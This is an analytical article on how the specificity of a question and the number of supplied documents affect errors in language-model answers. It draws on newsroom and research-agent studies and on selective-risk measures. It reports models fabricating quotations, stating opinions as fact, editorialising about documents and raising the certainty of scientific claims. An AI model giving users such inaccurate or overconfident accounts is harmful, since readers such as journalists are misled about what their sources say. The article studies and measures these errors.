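# How language-model answers change with the specificity of the question and the number of documents supplied

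## What the test varies and what it measures

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. It can therefore answer questions about documents a user supplies, and journalists, lawyers and researchers use such models on collections too large for one person to read. The answers contain errors, and the number and kind of errors can change when the user rewords the question or adds documents. To measure these changes on their own material, users can put several versions of a question to the same system over several sets of documents, check the answers against the documents, and compare the results. Each combination of a question version and a document set is called a test cell.

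*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three commercial tools with five questions, from very broad to very specific, on sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States.

### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens of English with about 75 words, though the count for the same text varies by model and language. A model's context is all the text it processes to produce an answer, including the question, any instructions, the documents and any earlier conversation. The context window is the maximum length of the context in tokens. Some models also generate reasoning that the user never sees, which takes up part of the window and leaves less room for documents.

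The 300 documents in the TikTok collection came to about 923,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which would make the collection about 2,300 pages long. In November 2026 most of Anthropic's current models had a context window of a million tokens in its chat product, so the collection would just fit. The size of the window depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a window of a million tokens in chat but 500,000 in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product.

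### Reading in full and retrieval

If all the documents fit in the model's context, a tool can include their full text. It can also use retrieval, searching the documents first and passing only some passages to the model. In Hagar and colleagues' experiment, Gemini received the full text of every document, while ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM used retrieval.

OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* describes how one such system retrieves text. When the user uploads a file, the software cuts the text into chunks and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software rewrites it as one or more search queries, finds chunks that share words with the queries or are close to them in meaning, ranks those chunks, and copies the best into the context. The model answers from these chunks, without any text the search missed.

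The amount of text passed to the model can be small. By default this system, which OpenAI scheduled for closure in August 2026, split documents into chunks of 800 tokens and passed the model at most 20 chunks, with a total limit of 16,000 tokens. For a collection of 923,000 tokens, that is 1.7%, or about 40 pages out of 2,300. The true share could be even lower because neighbouring chunks overlapped by half, so 20 consecutive chunks from one report would contain only 8,400 tokens of distinct text. One older model had a limit of five chunks, or about ten pages. Developers could change these settings. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* gives the same 800-token default for its newer interface. People who upload files through a chat window usually don't set or see such limits.

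Some products combine the two methods. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, that product pasted up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text straight into the context and left the remainder to search. It divided half of the allowance equally among the documents and the other half in proportion to what was left of each. An average document in the TikTok collection has about 3,100 tokens. Under this rule, with all 300 uploaded, the model would see roughly 370 of them, or 275 words. (The case is hypothetical. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* limited paid projects to between 25 and 40 files in November 2026, so a user would first have to merge the documents into larger files.)

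Other products change method as the collection grows. Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects* explains that Claude's projects load everything until the material approaches the context limit, then switch to retrieval automatically and show an indicator on the screen. NotebookLM, which the website Hive Mind reports is now named Gemini Notebook, retrieves first when a notebook contains many sources, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook*. An older Google help page said the switch happened when the sources exceeded the context window. Anthropic says that answers are as good after the switch as before it. A tester should check this, since a jump in errors between 100 and 300 documents might come mostly from the change of method rather than the extra documents.

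An answer's citations can also hide gaps in retrieval. In *Investigating undocumented File Search retrieval limits*, a post on Google's developer forum, Roy_Naquin describes uploading more than 15 academic papers and asking Gemini 2.5 Pro how the works of four authors relate to each other. In the logged run, the search returned five chunks from three papers. The answer had four citations, but only two pointed to a retrieved passage. Roy_Naquin attributes the other two to what the model had learned in training. This is one developer's experience with one model, but it is a good reason to record the passages the model received with each answer, where the interface shows them.

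### Five senses of specificity

Prompt specificity is how narrowly and completely a question states what the user wants. Different studies vary different aspects of it. Suppose the documents are hospital inspection reports and the starting question is "How did the number of infections that patients caught at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023?" Northfield is a large teaching hospital with plenty of press coverage.

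| What changes | The changed question |
|---|---|
| Breadth | How did the numbers of infections, falls and medication errors among patients at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? |
| Completeness | How did the number of infections that patients caught at the hospital change? |
| Precision of vocabulary | How did the number of nosocomial infections at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? |
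| Amount of detail demanded | How did the number of infections that patients caught at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? Give the count for each year and ward, with page numbers. |
| Rarity of the topic | How did the number of infections that patients caught at Little Marsh Clinic, which has twelve beds, change between 2019 and 2023? |

A question's breadth is separate from its completeness, though the two are easy to confuse. The broad question in the table covers three subjects and leaves nothing to guess, whereas the incomplete one covers a single subject but omits the hospital and the period. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified when nobody can settle its meaning without further context. They distinguish four kinds. The question may omit a necessary part, such as the hospital. It may use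 a name that fits several things, as it would if there were two Northfields. It may leave the perspective open, such as whether an outbreak begins with the first case or with the official declaration. Or it may leave the standard open, as in a question about the "worst" year.

Huang and colleagues also had models rewrite underspecified questions from standard collections into complete ones. The answering models, which worked without documents, scored higher on the rewritten questions in seven of eight comparisons. These gains are an upper bound because the rewriting models had been given the correct answers.

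The evidence that precise vocabulary helps is weaker. For the master's thesis *Prompt Engineering*, Schreiter (2024) replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives in test questions with more general or more specific ones. More specific words brought no significant gain in general across the four models tested, which included Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2, although each model did best within a certain range of specificity. Some swaps also change the correct answer. One of Schreiter's examples is "infection" and "sepsis", but sepsis is a dangerous response to infection, so a hospital's count of sepsis cases will differ from its count of infections. Replacing "caught in hospital" with "nosocomial" keeps the answer the same, so any change in the errors comes from the word.

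Asking for more detail gives the model more chances to make mistakes. If it gets one figure in every 50 wrong, a reply with two figures will usually be free of errors and a reply with 60 usually will not, even though the error rate per figure is the same. Unlike the other four properties, rarity hardly changes the wording of the question. The model is likely to have seen less about a rarer subject in training, so it would be less able to fill gaps in the documents from memory.

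Real questions tend to differ in several of these properties at once. In their broadest question, Hagar and colleagues asked for the dominant arguments for banning TikTok. In their most specific one, they asked for point-by-point information from particular court cases, with reference to testimony and data. The second question is both narrower and more detailed, so if a tool does worse on it, we can't tell from this comparison which property is responsible.

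In a retrieval tool, the question also steers the search. Google advises users of Gemini Notebook to be more specific because this helps the software locate the relevant passages. OpenAI lists weak support for summarisation among the known limitations of its file search. The evidence for a broad question may be spread over 50 documents when the search can return only 20 chunks, and the model then fails because it never received the rest. The effect of breadth may therefore depend on the number of documents, which is one reason to vary both in the same test.

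### Three quantities behind the number of documents

When a user adds documents, their total length in tokens and the amount of competing material normally grow too. Competing material includes distractors, which are passages that resemble the evidence but do not help answer the question, and rival statements, which give a different answer to the same question.

A tester can vary the number of documents, their total length, the distractors and the conflicting statements separately. Splitting one annual report into twelve monthly files raises the number of documents without changing the total length. Replacing summaries with the full reports adds length without adding documents. To add only distractors, the tester can replace the hospital's canteen menus with infection reports from a neighbouring hospital, keeping the number and length the same. Including a superseded draft with a different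 infection count would introduce a conflicting statement.

Hagar and colleagues let all three grow, as they would in a newsroom. They drew each set at random from the 300 documents but always included the two that the most specific question mentioned. At the average document length, the sets held about 31,000, 308,000 and 923,000 tokens. The number of documents and the total length both grew thirtyfold, while the two documents relevant to that question fell from a fifth of the set to less than 1%.

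Retrieval also separates the number of documents from the length of the context. Once the search returns its maximum number of chunks, say 20, adding documents does not lengthen the context. It adds candidates for the same 20 places, so a similar passage may displace the right one.

### Outcomes, coverage and selective risk

An answer can have any of the following outcomes, and a long answer can have several. A full labelling scheme divides some of these outcomes further.

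- Correct: the answer agrees with the documents and covers what the question asked.
- Wrong: the answer contradicts the documents, for instance with 41 infections where the report has 14.
- Fabricated: the answer states a fact, source or quotation that does not exist or is nowhere in the documents.
- Unsupported: the answer characterises a document, or draws a conclusion from it, in a way the document does not justify.
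- Incomplete: everything in the answer is right, but part of what the question asked for is missing.
- Off target: the answer is accurate about something else, such as another hospital or another year.
- Declined: the model gives no answer, or asks the user to clarify.

Because a model can decline, a bare count of errors can mislead. Researchers on selective prediction, the study of systems that may refuse to answer, use two figures instead. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those attempted answers that are wrong. With *N* questions, *C* correct answers and *E* errors, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines them as:

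Coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

Selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. With 10 documents, it answers 90 and gets 18 wrong. With 300 documents, it answers only 50 of the same questions and gets 10 wrong. It makes fewer errors only because it answers fewer questions. Selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, is 20% in both cases, while coverage falls from 90% to 50% and correct answers fall from 72 to 40.

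*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a more selective system can reach a lower risk but answers fewer queries. The risk falls if the system declines the questions it would have got wrong. The model in the example gave up right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so declining did not make it more reliable on the questions it answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends keeping risk and coverage separate and comparing systems by their risk at the same coverage.

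Whether a user should prefer the cell with fewer answers depends on how harmful an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores answers using a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer adds 1 − τ, an error subtracts τ, a refusal counts as zero, and the total is divided by *N*. This equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ), so the score is positive only if the share of attempted answers that are correct exceeds τ. At τ = 0.7, the 10-document cell scores 0.09 and the 300-document cell 0.05. At τ = 0.9, where one error cancels nine correct answers, the scores are −0.09 and −0.05. The 300-document cell is then the less harmful of the two, but refusing every question would be better for the user, with a score of zero.

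All these rates come from a limited number of questions. A 95% interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with an observed rate, given the sample size. For example, if 10 of 50 answers are wrong, the observed risk is 20% and the interval runs from about 11% to 33%.

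## A newsroom test that varied both the question and the documents

In a small experiment on TikTok, Hagar and colleagues varied both the question and the number of documents. They wanted to know what errors journalists would encounter when asking questions about a collection of documents for a story, so they used commercial tools that a reporter could subscribe to.

They searched the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and two databases, ProQuest and Westlaw, for material on the attempts to ban the app. They kept the 300 most relevant documents: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Then they wrote five questions.

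| Name in the paper | What the question asks for |
|---|---|
| Very broad | The dominant arguments for banning TikTok in the United States |
| Broad | A summary of the discussion of TikTok, drawn from the five most comprehensive documents |
| Medium | What executive or national orders argued, in the court cases, about TikTok as a national threat |
| Specific | The similarities or differences of "the case" in a court ruling and a newspaper article |
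| Very specific | The dominant arguments for a ban in that ruling, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers |

Every set included the ruling and the article. The ruling is the Supreme Court's decision of 17 January 2025 in *TikTok v. Garland*, and the article is a *Washington Post* guide to the case from eight days earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM each answered the five questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, accepted at most 100 documents in a project, so it answered them with only 10 and 100. This gave 40 answers, one for each combination of tool, question and document set. The tests took place in July and August 2025.

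One author then labelled every hallucination in the answers, sentence by sentence, and rated its severity. "Hallucination" here covers both fabrications and unsupported interpretations. A mild hallucination adds a questionable superficial detail, a moderate one is false but plausible, and an alarming one is a fundamental distortion or a complete invention.

### What was wrong with the answers

Twelve of the 40 answers, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination.

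| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Rate | 95% interval | Average number of hallucinations in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17–69% | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 | 40% | 20–64% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 13% | 4–38% | 3 |

The intervals are not in the paper. They were calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The paper's text gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but it appears to swap the two tools' figures, since only ChatGPT had 10 answers. The paper's other figures fit the table. Multiplying each tool's average by its number of faulty answers gives a total of 36 hallucinations, and the five alarming ones make up 14%, as Hagar and colleagues report. With the numbers of faulty answers swapped, as in the text, the total would be 31 and the share 16%.

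Half of the hallucinations were moderate, and 64% were moderate or alarming. This 64% is a share of the hallucinations, although the paper presents it as a share of the faulty answers. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim with no basis in the document it cited.

Two kinds of error were common. In the first, which Hagar and colleagues call editorialising, the tool characterised a document without any basis in its text. It might state that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was meant for lawyers. In the second, attribution drift, the tool repeated an opinion without saying whose it was. It stated a senator's view from a hearing as a fact about the dangers of TikTok, and it presented worries that a newspaper had quoted as the tool's own claims. Sometimes the answer kept a hedge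 such as "is seen as" but did not say who saw it that way. Both errors are easy to miss because the statement sounds reasonable and the document it describes exists.

Hagar and colleagues conclude that the tools invented interpretations rather than facts. This slightly understates the problem, since several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, which a journalist who checked only the characterisations and attributions would miss.

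A much larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found the same errors outside this collection. Journalists from 22 public media organisations rated more than 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems with opinion presented as fact in 6% of 2,709 answers. Copilot, for example, stated that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview with a politician. Editorialising was a significant problem in 141 (6%) of the 2,221 answers that drew on the broadcasters' own material. Quotations were inaccurate in 12% of the answers that contained them. The assistants found their sources on the web, so these rates don't carry over to answers based on a set of supplied documents.

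Models newer than those of 2025 still tend to remove doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings as newspaper reports. Depending on the model, between 44% and 75% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, as judged by another model that compared the pairs. Across all the rewriting tasks in the study, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Some did so by adopting the conventions of science journalism, writing that researchers "discovered" something that the original sentence only suggested.

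### The tool and the question

NotebookLM's rate was a third of Gemini's, but with only 15 answers each, the difference could be luck. If you wrote the 30 answers on cards, shuffled them and dealt them into two piles of 15, the 8 faulty answers would split 6 to 2, or more unevenly, about 21% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they treat a difference as established. Adding ChatGPT's answers to Gemini's gives 10 faulty answers out of 25, against NotebookLM's 2 out of 15, and the p-value is still about 15%. NotebookLM may well have been more reliable, but there are too few answers here to establish that.

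The evidence that the question mattered is stronger. On the "Specific" question, ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated in all five of their answers, one for each document set they received. On the other four questions, the same two tools gave 5 faulty answers out of 20. If the ten faulty answers had fallen at random among the 25, the chance of some question having all five of its answers faulty would have been only about 2%. That figure makes the finding look somewhat stronger than it is, because it leaves out NotebookLM, which did better on this question. Still, Hagar and colleagues' own results give little support to their advice that the choice of tool matters more than prompt engineering.

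These results don't show that specific questions cause more errors, because the "Specific" question is the only one of the five that names two documents and asks for a comparison. Its wording may also have led to errors. It asks for the similarities or differences of "the case", but the ruling and the article are about the same case, so it is unclear what the tool should compare. One obvious way to contrast a court ruling with a newspaper guide is to say who each was written for, and the annotator counted such remarks as hallucinations when the text did not support them.

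The other questions also differ in more than breadth. The "Broad" question has the tool choose the most comprehensive documents, and that choice changes with the set. The "Very broad" and "Very specific" questions are the most closely matched, since both ask for the dominant arguments for a ban, but they also differ in the detail they require.

The experiment shows very little about the effect of the number of documents. The paper has no full table of error rates by question and document count, and it gives results for every set size only for the "Specific" question. On that question, 100% of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers were already faulty with 10 documents, so adding documents could not raise the share. More documents might have led to more errors in each answer, but the paper reports the average number of errors per answer only by tool.

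The correct answer to the broadest question may depend on which documents are supplied, because the dominant arguments in ten randomly drawn documents may not be the dominant ones in all 300. A single draw of ten may also contain unusually easy or difficult documents, which only further draws of the same size would reveal.

### One answer and one annotator

Language models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. With one answer in each cell, the observed error rate can only be 0% or 100%. Suppose a tool's true error rate on some question is 30% with 10 documents and 60% with 300. Comparing one answer from each cell will show an increase in errors 42% of the time, no change 46% of the time, and an apparent improvement 12% of the time.

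That same summer, the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) published *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, a newsroom test that allowed for this variation. A team asked four chatbots to summarise transcripts and minutes of local government meetings, and ran every query five times.

The labels are uncertain too, because only one person assigned them. Two annotators independently labelled every answer in *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model answers with hallucinations marked. They agreed 91.8% of the time about whole answers and 78.8% of the time about the exact passages. At the same rate of disagreement on whole answers, a second annotator would have labelled about three of the 40 TikTok answers differently. That could noticeably change NotebookLM's rate, which is based on two faulty answers.

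Agreement is probably lower for the errors that were most common here. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts expressed more certainty, agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Deciding whether an answer has presented an opinion as fact requires a similar judgement.

A lone annotator can also overlook errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who checked answers about scholarly papers rarely noticed invented citation details. One expert caught some only because they involved the expert's own name. Specific kinds of hallucination were among the errors experts found most often once they had a list of error types to look for. The 30% in the TikTok experiment could therefore be too low as well as too high.

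### A follow-up on police records

Hagar (2026) followed up in *FieldGuide* with different documents, questions and software, so the study is not a replication. He gave GPT-5.5 five tasks on 38 documents that the Chicago Police Department had released in response to public-records requests. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could search and read in several steps before answering. It did each task once by opening the files directly, once using retrieval, and once using FieldGuide, Hagar's own map of the collection by topic.

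The 15 answers contained nine accuracy problems, one moderate and none severe. Six answers (40%) had at least one problem. This matches the share in the earlier study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Hagar now also counted omissions and wrong page counts. He found no fabricated sources or unsupported central claims. The problems may have been less severe because of the newer model, the ability to work in steps, the smaller collection or the easier tasks.

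| Task | Faulty answers out of three | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the whole collection | 3 | Wrong page and folder counts; an image listed as a PDF |
| Summarise Homeland Security training materials | 0 | None |
| Find and summarise a report on a trespassing incident | 0 | None |
| Reconstruct a use-of-force incident | 1 | Two officers' names missing |
| Propose five leads for stories | 2 | The number of rounds in ammunition purchases far too low; a wrong page cited |

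Five of the six faulty answers in this test came from the two most open-ended tasks, whereas the errors in the TikTok test were concentrated in a question about two named documents. These results don't conflict if each task has its own ways of failing, which is more likely than errors rising or falling steadily with specificity. Describing a whole collection involves counting, for example, while comparing two documents involves characterising them. Hagar ran each task only once per kind of access and calls for repeated runs on varied collections, so the pattern is tentative.

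Another test was less favourable to NotebookLM. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared literature reviews written by NotebookLM, Claude and OpenAI's agent Codex with a benchmark of 102 articles. NotebookLM altered seven quotations. One reviewer ranked its text second, behind Claude's, while the other ranked Codex's first. Hagar and colleagues had credited NotebookLM's low rate partly to its explicit citations, but a citation to the right article does not guarantee that the quotation is accurate.

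### Requirements for a better test

The 2025 rates describe products that are more than a year old, so anyone who wants to rely on a current tool needs new measurements. To learn more than the TikTok experiment could show, the tester should take these steps.

- Change one property of the question at a time and keep the task the same. A comparison of two documents should not stand in for a narrow version of a request for arguments.
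- Ask each question several times in every test cell, on more than one subject, after working out how many answers the smallest difference of interest requires.
- Keep the documents that hold the answer in every set, as Hagar and colleagues did for one question, and draw the others more than once at each size. Where the correct answer depends on the set, write a separate answer key for each.
- Have a second person label at least some of the answers without knowing which tool or cell they came from, and report how often the two annotators agree.
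- Label omissions and refusals as well as false statements, and record the length of each answer.
- Publish the number of answers and errors for every cell, along with the product, model version, settings and date.

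## Writing complete and incomplete versions of the same question

The five TikTok questions differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Completeness is easier to isolate, because a tester can delete one piece of information from a complete question and leave everything else alone. Both versions then have the same documents and the same intended answer, so a consistent difference between the replies comes from the missing information.

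Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, built complete and incomplete versions of questions on a large scale to test research agents, which are language-model systems that run their own searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they had three junior researchers use an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. When an answer disappointed them, the researchers rewrote the question and tried again.

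This gave 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first lacked. Of these 176 final questions, 45% added scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% added a technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer, such as a comparison to include. Some added more than one kind of information. These figures don't show how often people ask incomplete questions, because the researchers shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt.

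### Three removals from one question

Suppose the documents are again hospital inspection reports, and the question concerns MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Complete | How did the rate of MRSA infections at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? Compare the reported figures with those the inspectors found. |
| Scope removed | How did the rate of MRSA infections change? Compare the reported figures with those the inspectors found. |
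| Technical term removed | How did the rate of a serious infection at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? Compare the reported figures with those the inspectors found. |
| Preference removed | How did the rate of MRSA infections at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? |
| All three removed | How did the rate of a serious infection change? |

Without the scope, the model may report on another hospital or average several. Without the technical term, it may report on another infection. Without the preference, it will probably give the right figures but omit the comparison.

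Removing a term is different from replacing it with a synonym, because "a serious infection" could be any of a dozen.

The documents determine whether an incomplete question is ambiguous. If they cover only Northfield, the question is still clear without the hospital's name. Once the user adds reports on a second hospital, the same wording has two possible readings. The tester should therefore list the readings of each incomplete version that each document set supports.

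Deleting information from a complete question is safer than adding it to an incomplete one. Huang and colleagues added information to incomplete questions. Their classifier, which was right on only 71% to 77% of labelled questions, marked between 16% and 53% of the questions in four standard collections as underspecified. After a model rewrote the marked questions, GPT-4o's score on one collection rose from 37% to 57%, measured by the words its answers shared with the reference answers. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on quiz questions fell by this measure, from 76% to 74%, and it rose when a model judged the answers instead.

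However, the rewriting model was given the correct answer and instructed to make each question lead to it, so it could add clues along with the missing context. Huang and colleagues checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can identify an answer without repeating its words, as "the club that plays at the Etihad Stadium" does for Manchester City. Making incomplete questions by deleting information from complete ones cannot add such clues.

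The complete version of a question should state what determines the answer and leave out style preferences. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks and found that models often, but inconsistently, met requirements that the prompt left out. Stating all the requirements in one prompt lowered performance.

Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write the incomplete versions, and two of the researchers checked every one. They revised 6% to make them sound natural and 8% to obscure the technical terms properly. The team also had GPT-4o try to tell the generated versions from the questions people had first typed. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

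### Why both answers are scored against the complete question

Suppose a model receives the version without scope and correctly reports, with a citation, that MRSA infections at St Anne's Hospital fell by half. That answer is defensible given the question as written, but useless to a user who wants to know about Northfield.

Wen and colleagues measure what the user loses. Let *q* be the complete question and *q*ᵣ the same question without information *r*. Let *a*(*q*) be the agent's answer to *q*, and *S*(*a*; *q*) the score of an answer judged against *q*. The effect of the removal is an average over all questions that contain *r*:

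Δ = average of [*S*(*a*(*q*ᵣ); *q*) − *S*(*a*(*q*); *q*)]

The judge uses the complete question *q* for both scores. If it used *q*ᵣ for the first score, the St Anne's answer could get full marks, and the removal would not seem to make answers worse.

Δ can be negative even when the model answers reasonably. If a question has three equally plausible readings and the model picks one, it will miss the user's meaning two times out of three, however capable it is. A second label, for whether the answer fits the question as worded, separates reasonable guesses from bad answers.

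### What the research agents' answers lost

The questions came from ResearchQA (500), ScholarQA-Bench (several hundred) and DeepResearch Bench (all 100). Three agents answered them. Two, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, are fairly small models trained for this kind of work, and the third was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each answer met the criteria for the complete question. The scores below are averages out of 100. An asterisk marks a score that did not differ significantly from the complete version's score.

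| Collection and agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | No technical terms | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4* | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA, Tongyi | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4* | 43.1* | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5* | 48.9* | 49.6* | 37.7 |
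| ScholarQA-Bench, Tongyi | 43.8 | 41.4* | 35.7 | 39.5* | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7* | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Removing scope lowered the score significantly in seven of the nine comparisons, as did removing technical terms. Removing preferences did so in four. Wen and colleagues therefore advise users to put scope and terms first. The evidence on preferences is more limited because only 27 ResearchQA questions contained one. Average scores without the preference were 8 to 11 points lower, but these gaps are rough because the average for each removal covers only the questions that contained that kind of information. The significance tests compare each question with itself. A tester whose questions depend on a requested comparison should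 still test the effect of removing it.

The last column probably overstates how much the three removals together lower the scores. The 500 ResearchQA questions produced only 539 single removals, about one per question, so removing everything in the three categories should have lowered the scores only a little more than a single removal did, but they fell more than twice as far. The likely reason is that the instruction for this version told the rewriting model to remove all the important details and gave the three categories only as examples. A tester can avoid the problem by combining the single removals, as in the MRSA table.

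Two questions show how the losses arise. One was about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation with inhaled tranexamic acid. DR Tulu's answer to the complete version scored 83. When the question left out the operation, the answer dealt mainly with bleeding in the lungs and scored 42. On the other question, the score fell from 75 to 25 when "a fungus" replaced the name of a worm-trapping species.

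Removing other details did not lower the score. Answers to a question about how methotrexate works against moderate-to-severe eczema scored 100 whether or not it specified the severity. The score for a question about purifying biogas rose from 59 to 84, possibly by chance, when "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced sodium hydroxide and zeolite. The answer still discussed both substances, presumably because the rest of the question pointed to them.

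The tonsil example also shows that removing scope can make a question broader instead of incomplete. "What are the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding?" is a reasonable question on its own, and nothing in it suggests that the user has one operation in mind. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from the question being broader. To test completeness alone, the tester should choose deletions that leave out something needed to understand the question, as in "How did the rate change?", which doesn't specify the rate.

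Wen and colleagues also report that agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more points when all details were missing. This is partly because they had more points to lose. On ResearchQA, the best agent lost 60% of its score and the weakest lost 65%.

### How the searches changed

The answers may have drifted because the agents searched differently. In their search logs, all three agents moved more often from one aspect of the topic to another when all details were removed from the question, and less often narrowed a search by adding constraints. Fewer of their search words, as a share of the total, came from the user's question, and more were absent from the question, the earlier searches and the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues attribute these absent words to what the models learned in training. Part of the shift in wording occurs simply because a shorter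 question has fewer words to copy.

The agents also found more documents they had not seen before but did not make more use of them. The share of new search terms that came from documents already retrieved did not rise for any agent, and it fell for DR Tulu and Tongyi. More searching did not make up for the missing information, because no web document could show which operation the user had in mind.

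These agents searched the open web. The losses could be smaller in a search over a few hundred supplied documents, because there are fewer places to look. They could also be larger if the documents cover several similar cases, such as ten hospitals with the same kinds of infection.

### Whether hallucination really stayed the same

Wen and colleagues conclude that leaving information out of a question makes answers miss the user's need but does not increase hallucination. Their evidence is citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. When all details were removed, citation precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Across all the removals, the changes ranged from a 2.9-point fall to a 4.7-point rise, and none was significant.

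A non-significant result does not rule out a change, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to show how large the change could be. As a rough guide, if the change for GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 0.9. This assumes 387 questions, the most that could have entered the comparison. At the lower end, the share of cited documents that fail to support their claims would have risen from 29% to 34%, which many users would care about.

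Citation precision also misses some hallucinations, such as invented figures without a citation. The measure covers only two agents and two of the collections, and it leaves out any question for which the agent gave no final answer or cited nothing in either version.

The data do support the more modest conclusion that missing details hurt GPT-5.4's answers mostly by changing what they were about. On the same two collections, the model lost between a quarter and almost half of its score when all details were missing, while its citation precision changed by two points. Even with complete questions, though, about half of the documents DR Tulu cited did not support its claims.

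### Asking for the missing information or guessing

In Wen and colleagues' test, the agents rarely asked the user for missing details. When all details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the collection, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. The agents more often stated an assumption and went ahead, but in most cases their responses gave no sign that details were missing.

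Answers with a stated assumption lost more than the others in three of the four conditions. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed the gap mainly when the question's intended meaning was hardest to guess.

A reply that only asks for clarification meets almost none of the scoring criteria, so it lowers the average about as much as a failed answer, even when the request is sensible. If such replies scored zero on ResearchQA, GPT-5.4's other answers to the incomplete questions averaged about 26, still far below the 61 it scored on the complete ones.

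Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted requests for clarification separately. They took 142 factual questions with known answers and removed the person or thing each was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions without any documents. The researchers corrected labels that had counted requests for clarification as errors, and the results below use the corrected labels.

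| Outcome | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all prompts | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong, share of all prompts | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk: wrong, share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When information was missing, correct answers fell by almost half, but the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer barely changed because two shifts nearly cancelled out. From the published counts, about 15 in every 100 prompts went from a wrong answer to a request for clarification or a refusal, while a net 11 in 100 went from a right answer to a wrong one. When the models did answer, they were more likely to be wrong, and a paired test shows that this difference is far too large to be chance.

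The score with a threshold τ combines these outcomes by weighing correct answers against errors. At τ = 0.5, where one error cancels one correct answer, it falls from 0.11 for the complete questions to −0.01 for the incomplete ones, which drew slightly more errors than correct answers.

Selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, although the two asked for clarification about equally often. Fourteen of the 142 questions were flawed because they referred to answer options that the models were not given. Without these questions, selective risk still rose, from 34.1% to 48.8%.

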